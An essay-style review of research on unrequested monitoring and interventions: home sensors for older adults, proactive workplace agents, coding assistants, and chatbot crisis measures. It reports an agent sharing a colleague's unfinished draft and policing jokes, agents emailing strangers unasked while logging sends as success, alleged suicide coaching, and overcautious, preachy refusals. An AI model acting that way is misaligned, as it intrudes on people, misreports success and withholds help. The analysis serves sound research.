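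About four in five of these people were willing to share sensor data regularly with their family, and about as many with health workers. They also accepted much more monitoring when they imagined being ill. Their odds of accepting several sensors were then 3.7 times as high for the bedroom and 3.4 times as high for the bathroom as when they imagined being healthy. A family that installs sensors after an operation and never reviews the settings could therefore continue a level of monitoring that the person accepted only for the recovery.

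Berridge, Porwal and colleagues surveyed 825 people to study how designers could give older adults control over how others use technology in their care. They started from the position that older adults want this control, but that it was unclear how to provide it. An off switch isn't enough if a worried daughter phones whenever her mother uses it, because the mother then has to explain why she wants an afternoon to herself, which she had hoped to avoid.

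Age and frailty also change people's answers. In *Perceptions of In-home Monitoring Technology for Activities of Daily Living*, Camp, Johnston and colleagues (2022) showed pictures of monitoring devices to 33 people in the United Kingdom who lived independently. Seven of the 16 participants aged 70 or over would have accepted sensors around the home immediately, compared with three of the 17 aged 55 to 69. Most of the younger group would consider them later. The main attraction was reassurance, which the younger participants often considered from a carer's point of view. One woman said she would have loved such a system for her mother.

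People of that age often make decisions for parents in their eighties or nineties, and they may find it easier to see the benefits of a sensor in a parent's home than in their own. Surveys can repeat the problem by using younger adults as stand-ins for older users. For *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices*, Yi, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 506 Chinese adults about care devices designed to detect pain or distress, 167 as family carers and 339 as possible future users. The carers were slightly more favourable on several questions, though the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Only eight respondents were over 60, so the "users" were mostly guessing how they would feel decades later.

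Some older people have few reservations about monitoring. Eight of Jo's nine participants were glad to share their information with anyone who could help keep them safe, and some worried more that others would not know where they were, but they had lived with the system for only a day. For *In-Home Monitoring and Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults*, Choi (2019) interviewed 170 older South Koreans, of whom 13.5% would not share monitoring data with anyone. The rest preferred to share it with family and hospitals rather than with researchers, government agencies or insurers.

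Choi also found that people who lived alone were less willing to share information about their health, medication and toilet use than people who lived with others. This is a problem for the makers of these systems, which are designed largely for people living alone. However, Felber, Lipworth and colleagues (2024), in *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, report that living alone makes people more willing to accept monitoring, because nobody else would notice a fall. Perhaps people who live alone want someone to know when they fall, but not how often they use the toilet. If a system sends both kinds of information to the same relative, the person being monitored has to accept both or refuse both.

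### Who can speak for a person with dementia

Felber and colleagues interviewed 67 older people, relatives and professional carers in Switzerland. The older participants thought video surveillance was acceptable only for people with advanced cognitive decline, and they never imagined themselves in that situation. Their approval is therefore weak evidence of what they would want if they developed dementia.

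One relative in the same study favoured hidden sensors for her mother, who had dementia. She said her mother would not understand that they were there and so "wouldn't care at all". She may have been right about her mother's feelings, but most people would say that secret surveillance can wrong someone who never finds out about it. A measure based only on what the recipient feels misses that wrong and would give the most secret system the best score, so a good score doesn't show that the monitoring is acceptable.

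The mother might also feel the effects without knowing their cause. Her family might visit less often, or somebody might phone whenever she opened the fridge at night.

Relatives may misjudge what an older person values. Berridge and Wetle cite a study by Reamy and colleagues (2011) of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia, each paired with their carer. The carers consistently underestimated how important autonomy, control, family, safety and not being a burden were to the person they cared for. Because they underestimated safety too, their error wasn't simply to assume that the person valued safety over freedom. The study did not cover sensors, but a relative who misjudges how much someone values control is likely to misjudge how that person would feel about a camera.

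Managers of Medicaid programmes expect families to disagree about monitoring. In earlier research by Berridge, they reported struggling to decide when siding with the carer would be ethical.

People could instead record their wishes before they become ill. This would preserve their own view, but healthy people may predict their future feelings badly. Schoenfeld's participants became more willing to accept sensors when they merely imagined being ill, so someone who refuses all monitoring at 65 might welcome some of it at 85. Conversely, someone who approves of cameras for "people with dementia" may find one frightening when they no longer understand what it is for.

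In the earlier stages of cognitive decline, people can often answer for themselves. The participants in *I had eyes on me to help me* had cognitive decline milder than dementia and could explain what troubled and reassured them. Reamy's participants had dementia and could still answer questions about their values. Yet Berridge and Wetle, Yu and colleagues, and Pais and colleagues all excluded people with dementia or severe cognitive problems. That made interviews and consent easier, but it means much of the evidence comes from people who can still refuse.

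Berridge and Wetle suggest that some families need a chance to try a device and reconsider the decision later. For a person who can no longer answer questions, a trial would have to rely on behaviour, such as whether they pull off a wristband, cover a camera or become upset in a particular room. Such behaviour can show distress only about a device the person sees or feels, so a trial would not show what they would have thought of a sensor they never noticed.

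## AI assistants that act unasked at work

An AI assistant at work can read what people write, comment on documents, file bug reports and message colleagues. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one for the workplace chat program Slack. When its optional "ambient" behaviour is switched on, the assistant gives people information it judges they might need and follows up on discussions that have gone quiet. Everyone who reads the channel sees these messages, including people who didn't choose to switch the behaviour on.

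Google tried a similar assistant, Team Agent, on its own staff. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and it produced over 11,000 responses, some of them requested. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams about working with it for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*.

### What Team Agent could do

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could add it to chats, documents, code repositories and bug trackers as it would add a new colleague. People could tag it with a request, but it also acted without being asked. If someone mentioned a fault in a chat, it might file a bug report. It could schedule a meeting when people seemed to need one, or start a project document when they were trading ideas. It flagged work that departed from the team's earlier decisions, and it privately messaged people about how they spoke to each other. Its developers instructed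 it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate.

The developers also built in several safeguards:

- Every team member signed a consent agreement before the agent joined the team.
- An administrator chose which folders, documents and bug lists it could open, and members could adjust its access to files.
- It could start private conversations only with people on an approved list.
- It kept what people told it privately out of the group chats.
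- Anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug report to stop the agent from reading it.

Most of these controls limit what the agent may read and whom it may contact. They do little to limit how often it speaks in a group or to prevent comments that aren't worth making. Teams could give the agent instructions about when to comment, but one participant said that it agrees when you ask it to respond less, and you can't tell what has changed in its memory.

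The settings suggest that the developers expected people to tolerate a lot of initiative. But the developers also wanted to learn how people would react to a wide range of behaviours, so they may have turned the initiative up knowing that some of it would annoy people. The settings are therefore weaker evidence of a misjudgment than an ordinary product's defaults would be.

### Accurate messages that broke unwritten rules

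One participant told colleagues in a chat that a poster was coming along well. Team Agent, which had access to the team folder, posted the link. The poster wasn't ready, and its author hadn't wanted anyone to see it yet. The link was correct and the agent was allowed to open the file, but people on a team understand that being able to open a colleague's draft doesn't entitle them to share it.

On another occasion the agent compared documents, found inconsistencies between them, and left comments asking for corrections. The inconsistencies existed because some of the documents were older versions that nobody meant to keep up to date. The next morning, developers found many notifications and stopped their work to deal with them. The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because the vice-president was on the team, though executives don't normally fix bugs.

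It also had trouble telling a lively discussion from a quarrel. When colleagues added different points of view in a chat, it suggested that they meet to talk things over. One participant pointed out that somebody then has to decline a meeting that neither colleague wanted. Reading the suggestion takes a few seconds, but refusing it is awkward, and Bohns's experiments on requests suggest that people are bad at predicting how awkward others find it to refuse.

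The oddest problem came from the agent's reactions to messages. People in a chat take a reply or an emoji as a sign that somebody is dealing with a problem. One participant found that when the agent responded to a request for help without actually helping, colleagues assumed someone was handling it and said nothing. A designer who counted messages would miss this harm, because it comes from colleagues not replying.

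Checking the agent's facts would have caught few of these mistakes. Stricter rules have drawbacks too. The developers had separated private conversations from group chats to protect privacy, and some people found the agent less useful as a result. One participant said that a good project manager listens to what people say in private and acts on it tactfully in public. Another said that even engineers sometimes can't tell which information they should share widely.

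Whether a message is worth posting also depends on how many people will read it. If a message takes five seconds to read, posting it in a channel with 1,500 members can take up just over two hours of working time in total. It might still be worth posting if it prevents further interruptions. In a channel of that size, Team Agent noticed two people having a long exchange and suggested that they move to a side thread. A participant thought it had acted "very nicely", and the suggestion may have spared the other members dozens of messages.

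### Who retreated and who welcomed it

Some people started to avoid the agent. One moved sensitive conversations about hiring to a chat it couldn't see, and another did the same to keep some independence. A third thought their team might be using its chat less since the agent arrived. The agent's private messages about tone were especially unpopular. After it objected to a sarcastic joke, one participant called it "big brother", and another felt they had to be "super positive all the time" in case it complained.

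Qadri and colleagues note that Team Agent gathered and stored data much as the staff's existing email and chat systems did. People felt watched because it kept speaking up. Older people often stop noticing a sensor in the hall, but an agent that comments on people's jokes keeps reminding them that it is there. A company could therefore make such an agent feel less intrusive just by keeping it quiet, while it still read everything.

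Consent didn't work as well as the developers intended. One participant complained that nobody on the team had agreed to private messages, even though the agent could send them only to people on an approved list. An administrator set up that list and may not have explained it. Even with an explanation, people who sign a consent form before using an agent have to guess how its messages will feel.

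People who thought they had chosen the agent were much more forgiving. One compared it to a puppy that you can't trust yet but enjoy having around. A person who felt that management had imposed the agent disliked nearly everything it did unasked. The same mistake can therefore feel worse to someone who had no say in adopting the agent.

Others found it valuable. One participant called it a "lifesaver" but didn't want it to act human or offer praise. Another was grateful when it pointed out that their work had drifted from the team's plan. It also found a bug in a way that one engineer thought no human would have tried. Some people wanted more pushback from it. A manager could imagine being glad if an agent criticised their behaviour in a chat when no colleague dared to.

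People reacted in opposite ways to similar private messages from the agent. In a team channel, an engineering lead told the agent to stop talking. It replied privately that it would prefer to get such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the team, and a colleague thought the agent was encouraging good behaviour. Other people found such messages alarming, so no single estimate of how intrusive they are could have been right for everyone.

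Several participants suggested that an agent should earn its freedom as a new employee does, starting with small tasks. One team restricted Team Agent to internal chats, where mistakes did little damage. This is sensible, but a new colleague who is brilliant at debugging usually also knows not to tag the vice-president, whereas Team Agent could be excellent at debugging without having that social judgment. Watching it succeed at small technical tasks would therefore give a team little idea of how it would behave in a delicate conversation.

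### What 17 interviews can establish

Interviews like these can show that a problem exists and how it arises. Few designers would think to check whether an agent's emoji makes colleagues less likely to help each other until someone describes it happening. Interviews can also reveal that a safeguard that looks sound, such as the approved list, fails in practice.

We can't tell from these 17 interviews how common any of this is. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both favourable and unfavourable views, so the share of critics among them can't be used to estimate the share among other users. We also can't tell how many of the 11,000 responses people welcomed, ignored or resented. All 17 worked for one technology company, on teams that had adopted the agent, and 11 were software engineers. The interviewers had no part in building the agent and kept the raw interviews from its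 developers, which probably made people franker. But the claim that a team used its chat less is only an impression. The researchers could have checked it by comparing message counts from before and after the agent arrived.

A single interview also can't show how opinions change. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams through weekly chat sessions with an agent that decided when to speak. In nine teams it challenged the group when members agreed too quickly, and in eight it encouraged quiet members to contribute. Students rated the encouraging agent less helpful throughout, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". Yet the teams with that agent rated their own teamwork lower than the other teams did at the start and higher by the end.

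A trial that ended after one session would not have shown this reversal, but the reversal doesn't prove that the encouragement worked. The teams that found their agent least helpful tended to improve most, perhaps because they bonded over putting up with it. Students rated each agent more helpful in sessions when it said more, so less talk is not always better, at least when the software limits the agent to about 30% of the turns, as it did here.

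### The right moment to interrupt a programmer

Programming tools can record what people do with each suggestion, which gives a clearer view of timing. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, built an assistant into Fleet, a code editor from the software company JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days on their own work. It offered advice on code quality 229 times, at three kinds of moment:

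- **After a commit**, when a developer has just recorded a finished piece of work. Developers opened 52% of these 155 offers.
- **After an unclear request to the AI.** Developers opened 46% of these 35 offers, dismissed 23% and ignored the rest.
- **After rejecting an edit the AI had suggested.** Developers opened 31% of these 39 offers and dismissed 62%.

Opening an offer only meant looking at the advice, so these figures don't show how often developers accepted it.

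Kuo and colleagues attribute the pattern to mental workload. A programmer in the middle of a change has to keep many details in mind, and an interruption can make the programmer lose track of them. After a commit, those details are recorded in the code, and the programmer is already thinking about whether the work is good enough. Earlier research found that mental workload falls at boundaries between tasks like this one.

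The designers guessed wrong when they had the assistant offer more help after a programmer rejected an edit. They reasoned that someone who turns down a suggestion may still need help, but a programmer may reject an edit because they know exactly what they want and would rather write it themselves. One developer said the offers felt "like advertisement".

The study doesn't isolate timing. The assistant offered a review after a commit and an alternative after a rejection, and people may simply prefer reviews. The reviews also appeared in a corner of the screen, while the alternatives appeared next to the cursor. A micro-randomised trial could separate these explanations by showing the same advice in the same place at random moments. The difference between 52% and 46% is also too small to mean much, since it amounts to about two of the 35 offers after unclear requests.

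The rates stayed fairly steady over the five days, but the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8. Kuo and colleagues take the steady rates as a sign that developers did not tire of the offers. However, if the developers who disliked the assistant stopped using it, the rate among those who remained could hold steady even as overall opinion got worse.

Developers took 45 seconds on average to respond to code the assistant suggested unasked, compared with 101 seconds for code they had requested. This could be because well-timed advice is easier to absorb, or because the unasked suggestions were mostly ready-made changes, while the requested ones were more often examples that the developer had to adapt. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions in the chat as reliable, so a quick response didn't necessarily mean they trusted the code.

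Better timing wouldn't suit everyone. One developer wanted a review after every commit without having to ask, and another found dismissing unneeded offers annoying.

### Faster work that people did not enjoy

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how much unasked suggestions help and how people feel about them. They had 65 students program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions. They randomly assigned each student one of three versions of the suggesting assistant.

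The standard version waited until the student had paused for five seconds, and left at least 20 seconds between suggestions. The researchers chose these delays after trying the assistant with four people. If the student started typing again before a suggestion was ready, the assistant didn't show it. It also offered help as soon as the student's code produced an error. A second version could show how a suggestion would change the student's code. A third, "persistent" version waited only five seconds between suggestions and showed five at a time instead of three.

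| Assistant | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent assistant helped students pass almost as many extra tests as the one with previews, but far fewer students liked it. Students called it distracting and annoying. A company that tracked only how much work people finished would see little difference between the two assistants, and might not learn that half the users of the persistent one wanted to go back to ordinary chat.

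Students with the persistent assistant opened more suggestions per task than those with the standard one (9.5 compared with 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 compared with 3.1). These differences were not statistically reliable. If they are real, the extra suggestions drew students' attention without giving them more they could use.

The comparison to ordinary chat has a problem because only the assistants that made suggestions could see the student's code. One student said the assistant that made suggestions was better "because it had more context". Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the code rather than from speaking first. Testing this would require an assistant that could see the code but waited for a question.

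Comparing the three versions avoids this problem, since all could see the code. But the persistent version also lacked some of the standard version's instructions, so the experiment can't show whether students disliked the frequency, number or quality of its suggestions. Students with 20 minutes to finish a set task may also welcome more help than professionals working on code they know well.

### Why an offer of help can feel like criticism

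The students complained mostly about distraction and irrelevance. Harari and Amir found that unasked help can also hurt people's pride, in a study where workers imagined getting help with a presentation.

A person who asks for help decides which part of a job to share. When the helper speaks first, the helper makes that decision, and the obvious reason is that the person seems to be struggling. Harari and Amir draw on research showing that people want to see themselves as competent and independent, and that they defend this view when something challenges it, for example by refusing the help or thinking less of the helper. If so, even accurate and well-timed advice can be unwelcome, because the offer itself challenges how the person sees themselves.

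Judging from the averages and spreads in the first experiment, unasked help increased workers' sense of threat by about 0.8 standard deviations when it came from a colleague, conventionally a large effect, and by about 0.24 when it came from ChatGPT, a small one. Among workers who imagined help from ChatGPT, whether the help was requested explained less than 1% of the variation in threat.

Workers found unasked help about equally threatening from ChatGPT and from a colleague. The gap between unasked and requested help was smaller for ChatGPT because workers found its requested help more threatening than a colleague's. Harari and Amir suggest that people are comfortable asking colleagues for help because colleagues trade favours, and that this custom doesn't extend to software. Another possibility is that some workers felt they ought to manage without AI.

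In the second experiment, threat was about 0.35 standard deviations higher than with requested help when the assistant offered help and waited for permission, and about 0.29 higher when it provided a finished draft. Asking first therefore did not measurably soften the implied criticism.

Workers were also less willing to accept help they had not requested. Their average willingness rating fell from 6.24 to 5.46 for help from a colleague and from 5.43 to 4.91 for help from ChatGPT. They were about as willing to accept unrequested help from a colleague as requested help from ChatGPT.

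Threat explains only part of the fall in willingness. In Harari and Amir's model, each extra point of threat is associated with a fall of 0.42 in willingness. Unasked help from ChatGPT raised threat by 0.33 points, which would lower willingness by about 0.14, roughly a quarter of the total fall. By the same rough calculation, threat accounts for just over half of the fall when the help came from the colleague. Distraction or a wish for control might explain the rest. The model can't prove that threat causes reluctance, because the experimenters varied who spoke first and only measured how threatened people felt.

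Some of the Google staff's reactions fit this account. One said people dislike being "babysat" by an agent that manages them, and another thought that only managers should give feedback. Several described Team Agent as an intern or an apprentice, roles junior to their own. Earlier research by Harari and others found that unrequested help is more threatening when it comes from someone of higher status.

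Harari and Amir propose some remedies but have not tested them. An assistant could help only on request at first and take more initiative later, or present its ideas as additions to the user's own draft. They also suggest that it praise the user's work before offering to improve it. The interviews at Google give some reason to doubt this last idea, because several people found the agent's praise insincere or uncomfortable.

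### People who never agreed to hear from an agent

Google's teams could remove Team Agent from their chats, but the people whom AI Village's agents thanked by email in December 2025 had no such choice. The organisers told the agents in their opening message, which AI Digest reproduces, that an act of kindness would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. According to the page's account of the week, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which may contain errors, the agents instead carefully checked that each email had been sent. One agent had logged 157 acts by Christmas Day, while the only confirmed warm reply had come from a chair-caning business. Dan Abramov, a programmer, wrote back that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'", and Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop." Binksmith then barred the agents from emailing anyone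 who had not contacted them first. He told Willison that he and his colleagues probably should have done so when the agents began emailing organisations during an earlier project on poverty. Other people's agents have since sent unsolicited emails too. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, quotes one that introduced itself as autonomous and said it had been reading sign-up forms.

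## Chatbots that step in for the user's own good

Most interruptions from an assistant at work are about the work, but a chatbot may also interrupt because of the user's own state, by suggesting a rest, giving the number of a crisis line, or alerting a relative. The user started the conversation but didn't ask for these interventions. The company running the chatbot has to estimate both how much trouble the user is in and how the user will feel about the intervention.

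### What triggers each intervention

The mildest intervention is the break reminder, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in August 2025. It read "is this a good time for a break?" (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*). A long session triggers it, whatever the user has been writing about. OpenAI promised to keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful". They were still in use in late 2026, including in the version for teenagers.

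Crisis messages depend on what the user writes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company trains ChatGPT to refer anyone who expresses suicidal intent to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Anthropic trains Claude to do much the same, and adds a classifier, a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai and shows a banner listing helplines. According to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, the classifier also flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, so a novelist who is not at risk may see the banner.

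In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that switched ChatGPT to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system decided this for each message and ChatGPT named the active model only if the user asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). In October OpenAI retrained its faster standard model to handle distress and sent many of these messages to it instead (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that the company later stopped sending sensitive messages to its reasoning model, partly because it considered the newer GPT-5.2 Instant good enough.

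Other interventions reach people outside the conversation. A parent who has linked their account to a teenager's can get an alert when the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026. Adults can name a trusted contact, a feature that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) launched in May. It works in four steps:

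1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the case, with a target of under an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and none of the conversation.

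OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to look for warning signs that build up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation if there is a serious safety concern. A question that looks ordinary by itself may get a more cautious answer because of something the user wrote on another day.

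### How many people a detector interrupts wrongly

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

The number of wrong interruptions depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of the 1,500 people it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of the other 998,500 it flags). OpenAI did not give either rate with this estimate. If the sensitivity were 90% and the false-alarm rate 1%, the detector would correctly interrupt 0.9 × 1,500 = 1,350 people and wrongly interrupt 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985, or about 7.4 wrong interruptions for each correct one.

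A company can change both rates by making the detector stricter or looser. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented rates as well:

| Detector setting | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Reached rightly | Missed | Interrupted wrongly | Wrong per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 900 | 600 | 999 | 1.1 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 7.4 |
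| Loose | 98% | 5% | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 34 |

The last column understates how many people are wrongly interrupted to reach those who are hardest to detect. Going from strict to middle reaches 450 more people and wrongly interrupts about 9,000 more, or about 20 for each additional person reached. Going from middle to loose reaches only 120 more and wrongly interrupts about 40,000 more, or about 333 for each.

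The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. If the share of users who show suicidal signs has not changed since 2025, 1.5 million people show them each week. The middle setting would miss 150,000 of these people and wrongly interrupt about 10 million others.

Even a low false-alarm rate per message adds up over many messages. If a detector wrongly flags one message in 1,000 and a person sends 50 messages a week, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. This assumes that the errors are independent, but in practice they probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as nurses, novelists and psychology students.

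OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Its 0.15% figure is an estimate, and it warns that the figure may change materially as its methods improve.

Human review can protect the trusted contact from most false alarms. Suppose all million users had named a contact, the detector worked at the middle setting, and reviewers confirmed 90% of correct flags and 5% of false ones. Contacts would hear about 1,215 people who showed suicidal signs and 499 who did not. But all 11,335 flagged users would have seen the warning, which ChatGPT shows before the review, and a stranger would have reviewed each case. OpenAI describes its review team as small, so presumably either the real trigger is much narrower or few people have signed up.

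### How the messages feel to people in distress

For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots such as Pi and ChatGPT for their mental health. Most valued the chatbot as a patient listener, but most also found that its safety measures disrupted this. Some found the scripted warnings merely awkward, while others felt rejected when they most needed someone to talk to. One 18-year-old compared the experience to losing "your last chance to talk to people".

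A woman with depression told the chatbot she had already called a local crisis line and it hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept telling her to see a professional. A referral makes sense only if the person has somewhere better to go, and many participants had turned to chatbots because they couldn't get therapy or it hadn't worked for them. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that develops guidance for the industry, notes that many people rely on chatbots as their main or only source of mental health support.

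One man began to avoid the subjects that had set off a warning, because "it almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". If others do the same, the warnings make distress harder to detect the next time. The calculation above leaves out this harm because it counts every message that reaches a person at risk as a success, even though some of the people who felt most hurt by these messages were in distress.

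Nineteen volunteers can't show how common such reactions are. Most lived in rich countries, had milder conditions and were comfortable with technology, and they may have volunteered because they liked chatbots. The interviews took place in early 2024, before the current models and most of the interventions described here. People whom a chatbot had seriously harmed were also unlikely to take part, so the lack of stories about serious harm is weak evidence that chatbots are safe without these measures.

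More recent interviews with adolescents who had self-injured suggest that the problem persisted after those early models. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, one participant described therapy chatbots that refused to discuss self-injury at all, although "sometimes I need to talk about it". Others got answers but found them too generic for their situation at the time.

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports a randomised trial comparing a mental-health chatbot that made limited use of generative AI with a rules-based one. All the generated text passed a safety review, there were no serious adverse events, and the safeguards did not appear to spoil the user experience. But the trial tested the whole product, so it can't show how people felt when a safeguard interrupted them. The researchers suggest a future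 study that removes the safeguards one at a time to find out what each contributes.

### What the public complaints can show

The model switching of September 2025 drew what Turley called "strong reactions" from users. Some may have disliked the stricter answers, and others may have missed GPT-4o, the model they had chosen. The Decoder emphasised that ChatGPT did not notify users of the switch. Like the complaints about AI Village's emails, these complaints can't show how many people minded.

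Complaints can still reveal a misjudgment when the company accepts them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* acknowledged feedback that the previous model could seem "overly cautious or preachy" on sensitive topics. 9to5Mac quotes OpenAI as admitting that the model sometimes made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and gives "Stop. Take a breath." as an example of what OpenAI wanted to remove. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, people who only wanted information felt "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions.

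This resembles the threat workers felt from unrequested help, since telling a calm person to breathe implies that they are panicking. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks", and in this case it learned about them from users after releasing the model.

### The case for stepping in

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT coached people to commit suicide, encouraged paranoia and gave dangerous medical advice (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents, friends or the authorities what they had told the chatbot. If that is true,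 ChatGPT failed to step in and also steered young people away from others who might have.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The Associated Press notes that all of them may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI launched the version for teenagers, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer. In its reply, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, age-specific protections and break reminders. The break reminders hardly address the allegation about suicide, because they are triggered by session length.

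In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when someone first mentioned suicide but, after many more messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also found that harmful content had got through because its classifiers underestimated how serious the content was.

A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media group Common Sense Media, found further gaps after running more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version launched. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. Testers also wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no parent alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.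 A parent who relies on the alerts may take the absence of alerts as a sign that all is well, and would then be worse off than a parent who never had them.

A company that tried only to make its interventions less annoying would do best by never intervening. In the example above, the chatbot would then interrupt nobody wrongly, but it would miss all 1,500 people. Asking those people whether they welcomed a message wouldn't settle whether sending it was right, because someone planning suicide may bitterly resent the message that saves them.

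How many wrong interruptions are acceptable depends on what each one does to the person. Suppose one in 10,000 crisis messages that reach the right person prevents a death. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one would mean about 3.3 million wrong interruptions for each extra life saved. If each interruption is a banner that takes five seconds to dismiss, the total is about 4,600 hours, or about six months. Most people would surely think a life worth that. They might hesitate if the intervention were an alert to a parent, since 3.3 million families would have a frightening conversation about a child who was in no danger.

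The calculation also assumes that the message never harms the people it is meant for. If it prevents one death in 10,000 but leads one person in 5,000 to give up on getting help and die, it causes more deaths than it prevents, and reducing false alarms won't fix that. Both numbers are invented, but given the reactions that Siddals and colleagues heard, a message could have the second effect. Whether the message works therefore depends partly on how it feels to a person at risk.

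Siddals and colleagues argue that scripted referrals may restrict a chatbot just when it could help most, and that a safer response would be more flexible. A chatbot can give the helpline number and keep talking. Claude's banner doesn't have to end the conversation. In an example OpenAI published in 2025, ChatGPT suggests professional help to a frightened user and then asks what feels most frightening. Continuing the conversation should make users feel less rejected, but the model must keep responding safely in long conversations, where OpenAI's safeguards had been weakest.

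### What the companies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed figures on whether their models respond to distress as intended, but these publications don't measure how the interventions felt to users.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its new model complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The guidelines drew on advice from clinicians, who agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. In May 2026, OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

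Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. In the longer test, Anthropic considered the burden on users by checking whether the model offered resources "without being overbearing". But the prompts came from test scenarios, and a model that meets the company's idea of tact may still seem overbearing to someone in distress.

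Claude Opus 4.5 also refused just 0.075% of harmless requests on these subjects. That figure counts only refusals, so it doesn't show how often people see a crisis banner needlessly, as when a novelist gets a full answer with the banner above it.

OpenAI came closest to asking users how intrusive an intervention feels when it tested its safety summaries. People had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries, but OpenAI ran this comparison on everyday chats, where the summaries should rarely change anything. The comparison can't show how a person feels when ChatGPT becomes cautious because of last week's conversation.

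It would be wrong to withhold crisis messages from a random half of the people at risk, but a company could randomly vary the form of the message. For example, some people could see a banner while the conversation continues, and others could see the same helpline within the chatbot's reply. The company could then compare how many people contact a helpline, how many stop talking to the chatbot, and how they rate the message a few days later. It should also collect ratings from people the detector flagged wrongly and keep them separate, because wording that comforts someone in crisis may irritate someone who is writing a novel.

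## Tests of when language models choose to speak

An assistant following an ordinary conversation has to choose when to speak, unlike a crisis banner, which has a fixed trigger. In 2026 several research groups tested how well language models make this choice. They showed a model a chat, a student's working or a computer screen as it developed, and recorded when the model stepped in.

### Placing a message in a group chat

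*When Should AI Chime In?* introduces PITCH, a test that compares models with the conversations' participants. The researchers recruited 89 people, many of them from universities, for 35 typed chats in groups of two to four. Each group spent 15 to 25 minutes discussing a research question or planning something such as a weekend trip. Participants then reread their chats and wrote messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, such as how long the train from Boston to New York takes. They wrote 384 messages in total, using a search tool and AI drafting.

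Group members then marked the ideal turn for each message and the range of acceptable turns, or marked that the message should not appear at all. They could revise their answers after seeing one another's. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments (4%) were that a message should not appear, which is unsurprising because people had written the messages to be helpful. PITCH therefore tests how well a model times useful messages, but includes few cases where it should stay silent.

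The members all chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of the messages. The earliest and latest ideal turns were at most two turns apart for half of the messages, but at least 19 turns apart for a tenth of them. The median chat was 52 turns long. The members agreed more about which turns were acceptable, and 77% of the messages had at least one turn that was acceptable to everyone.

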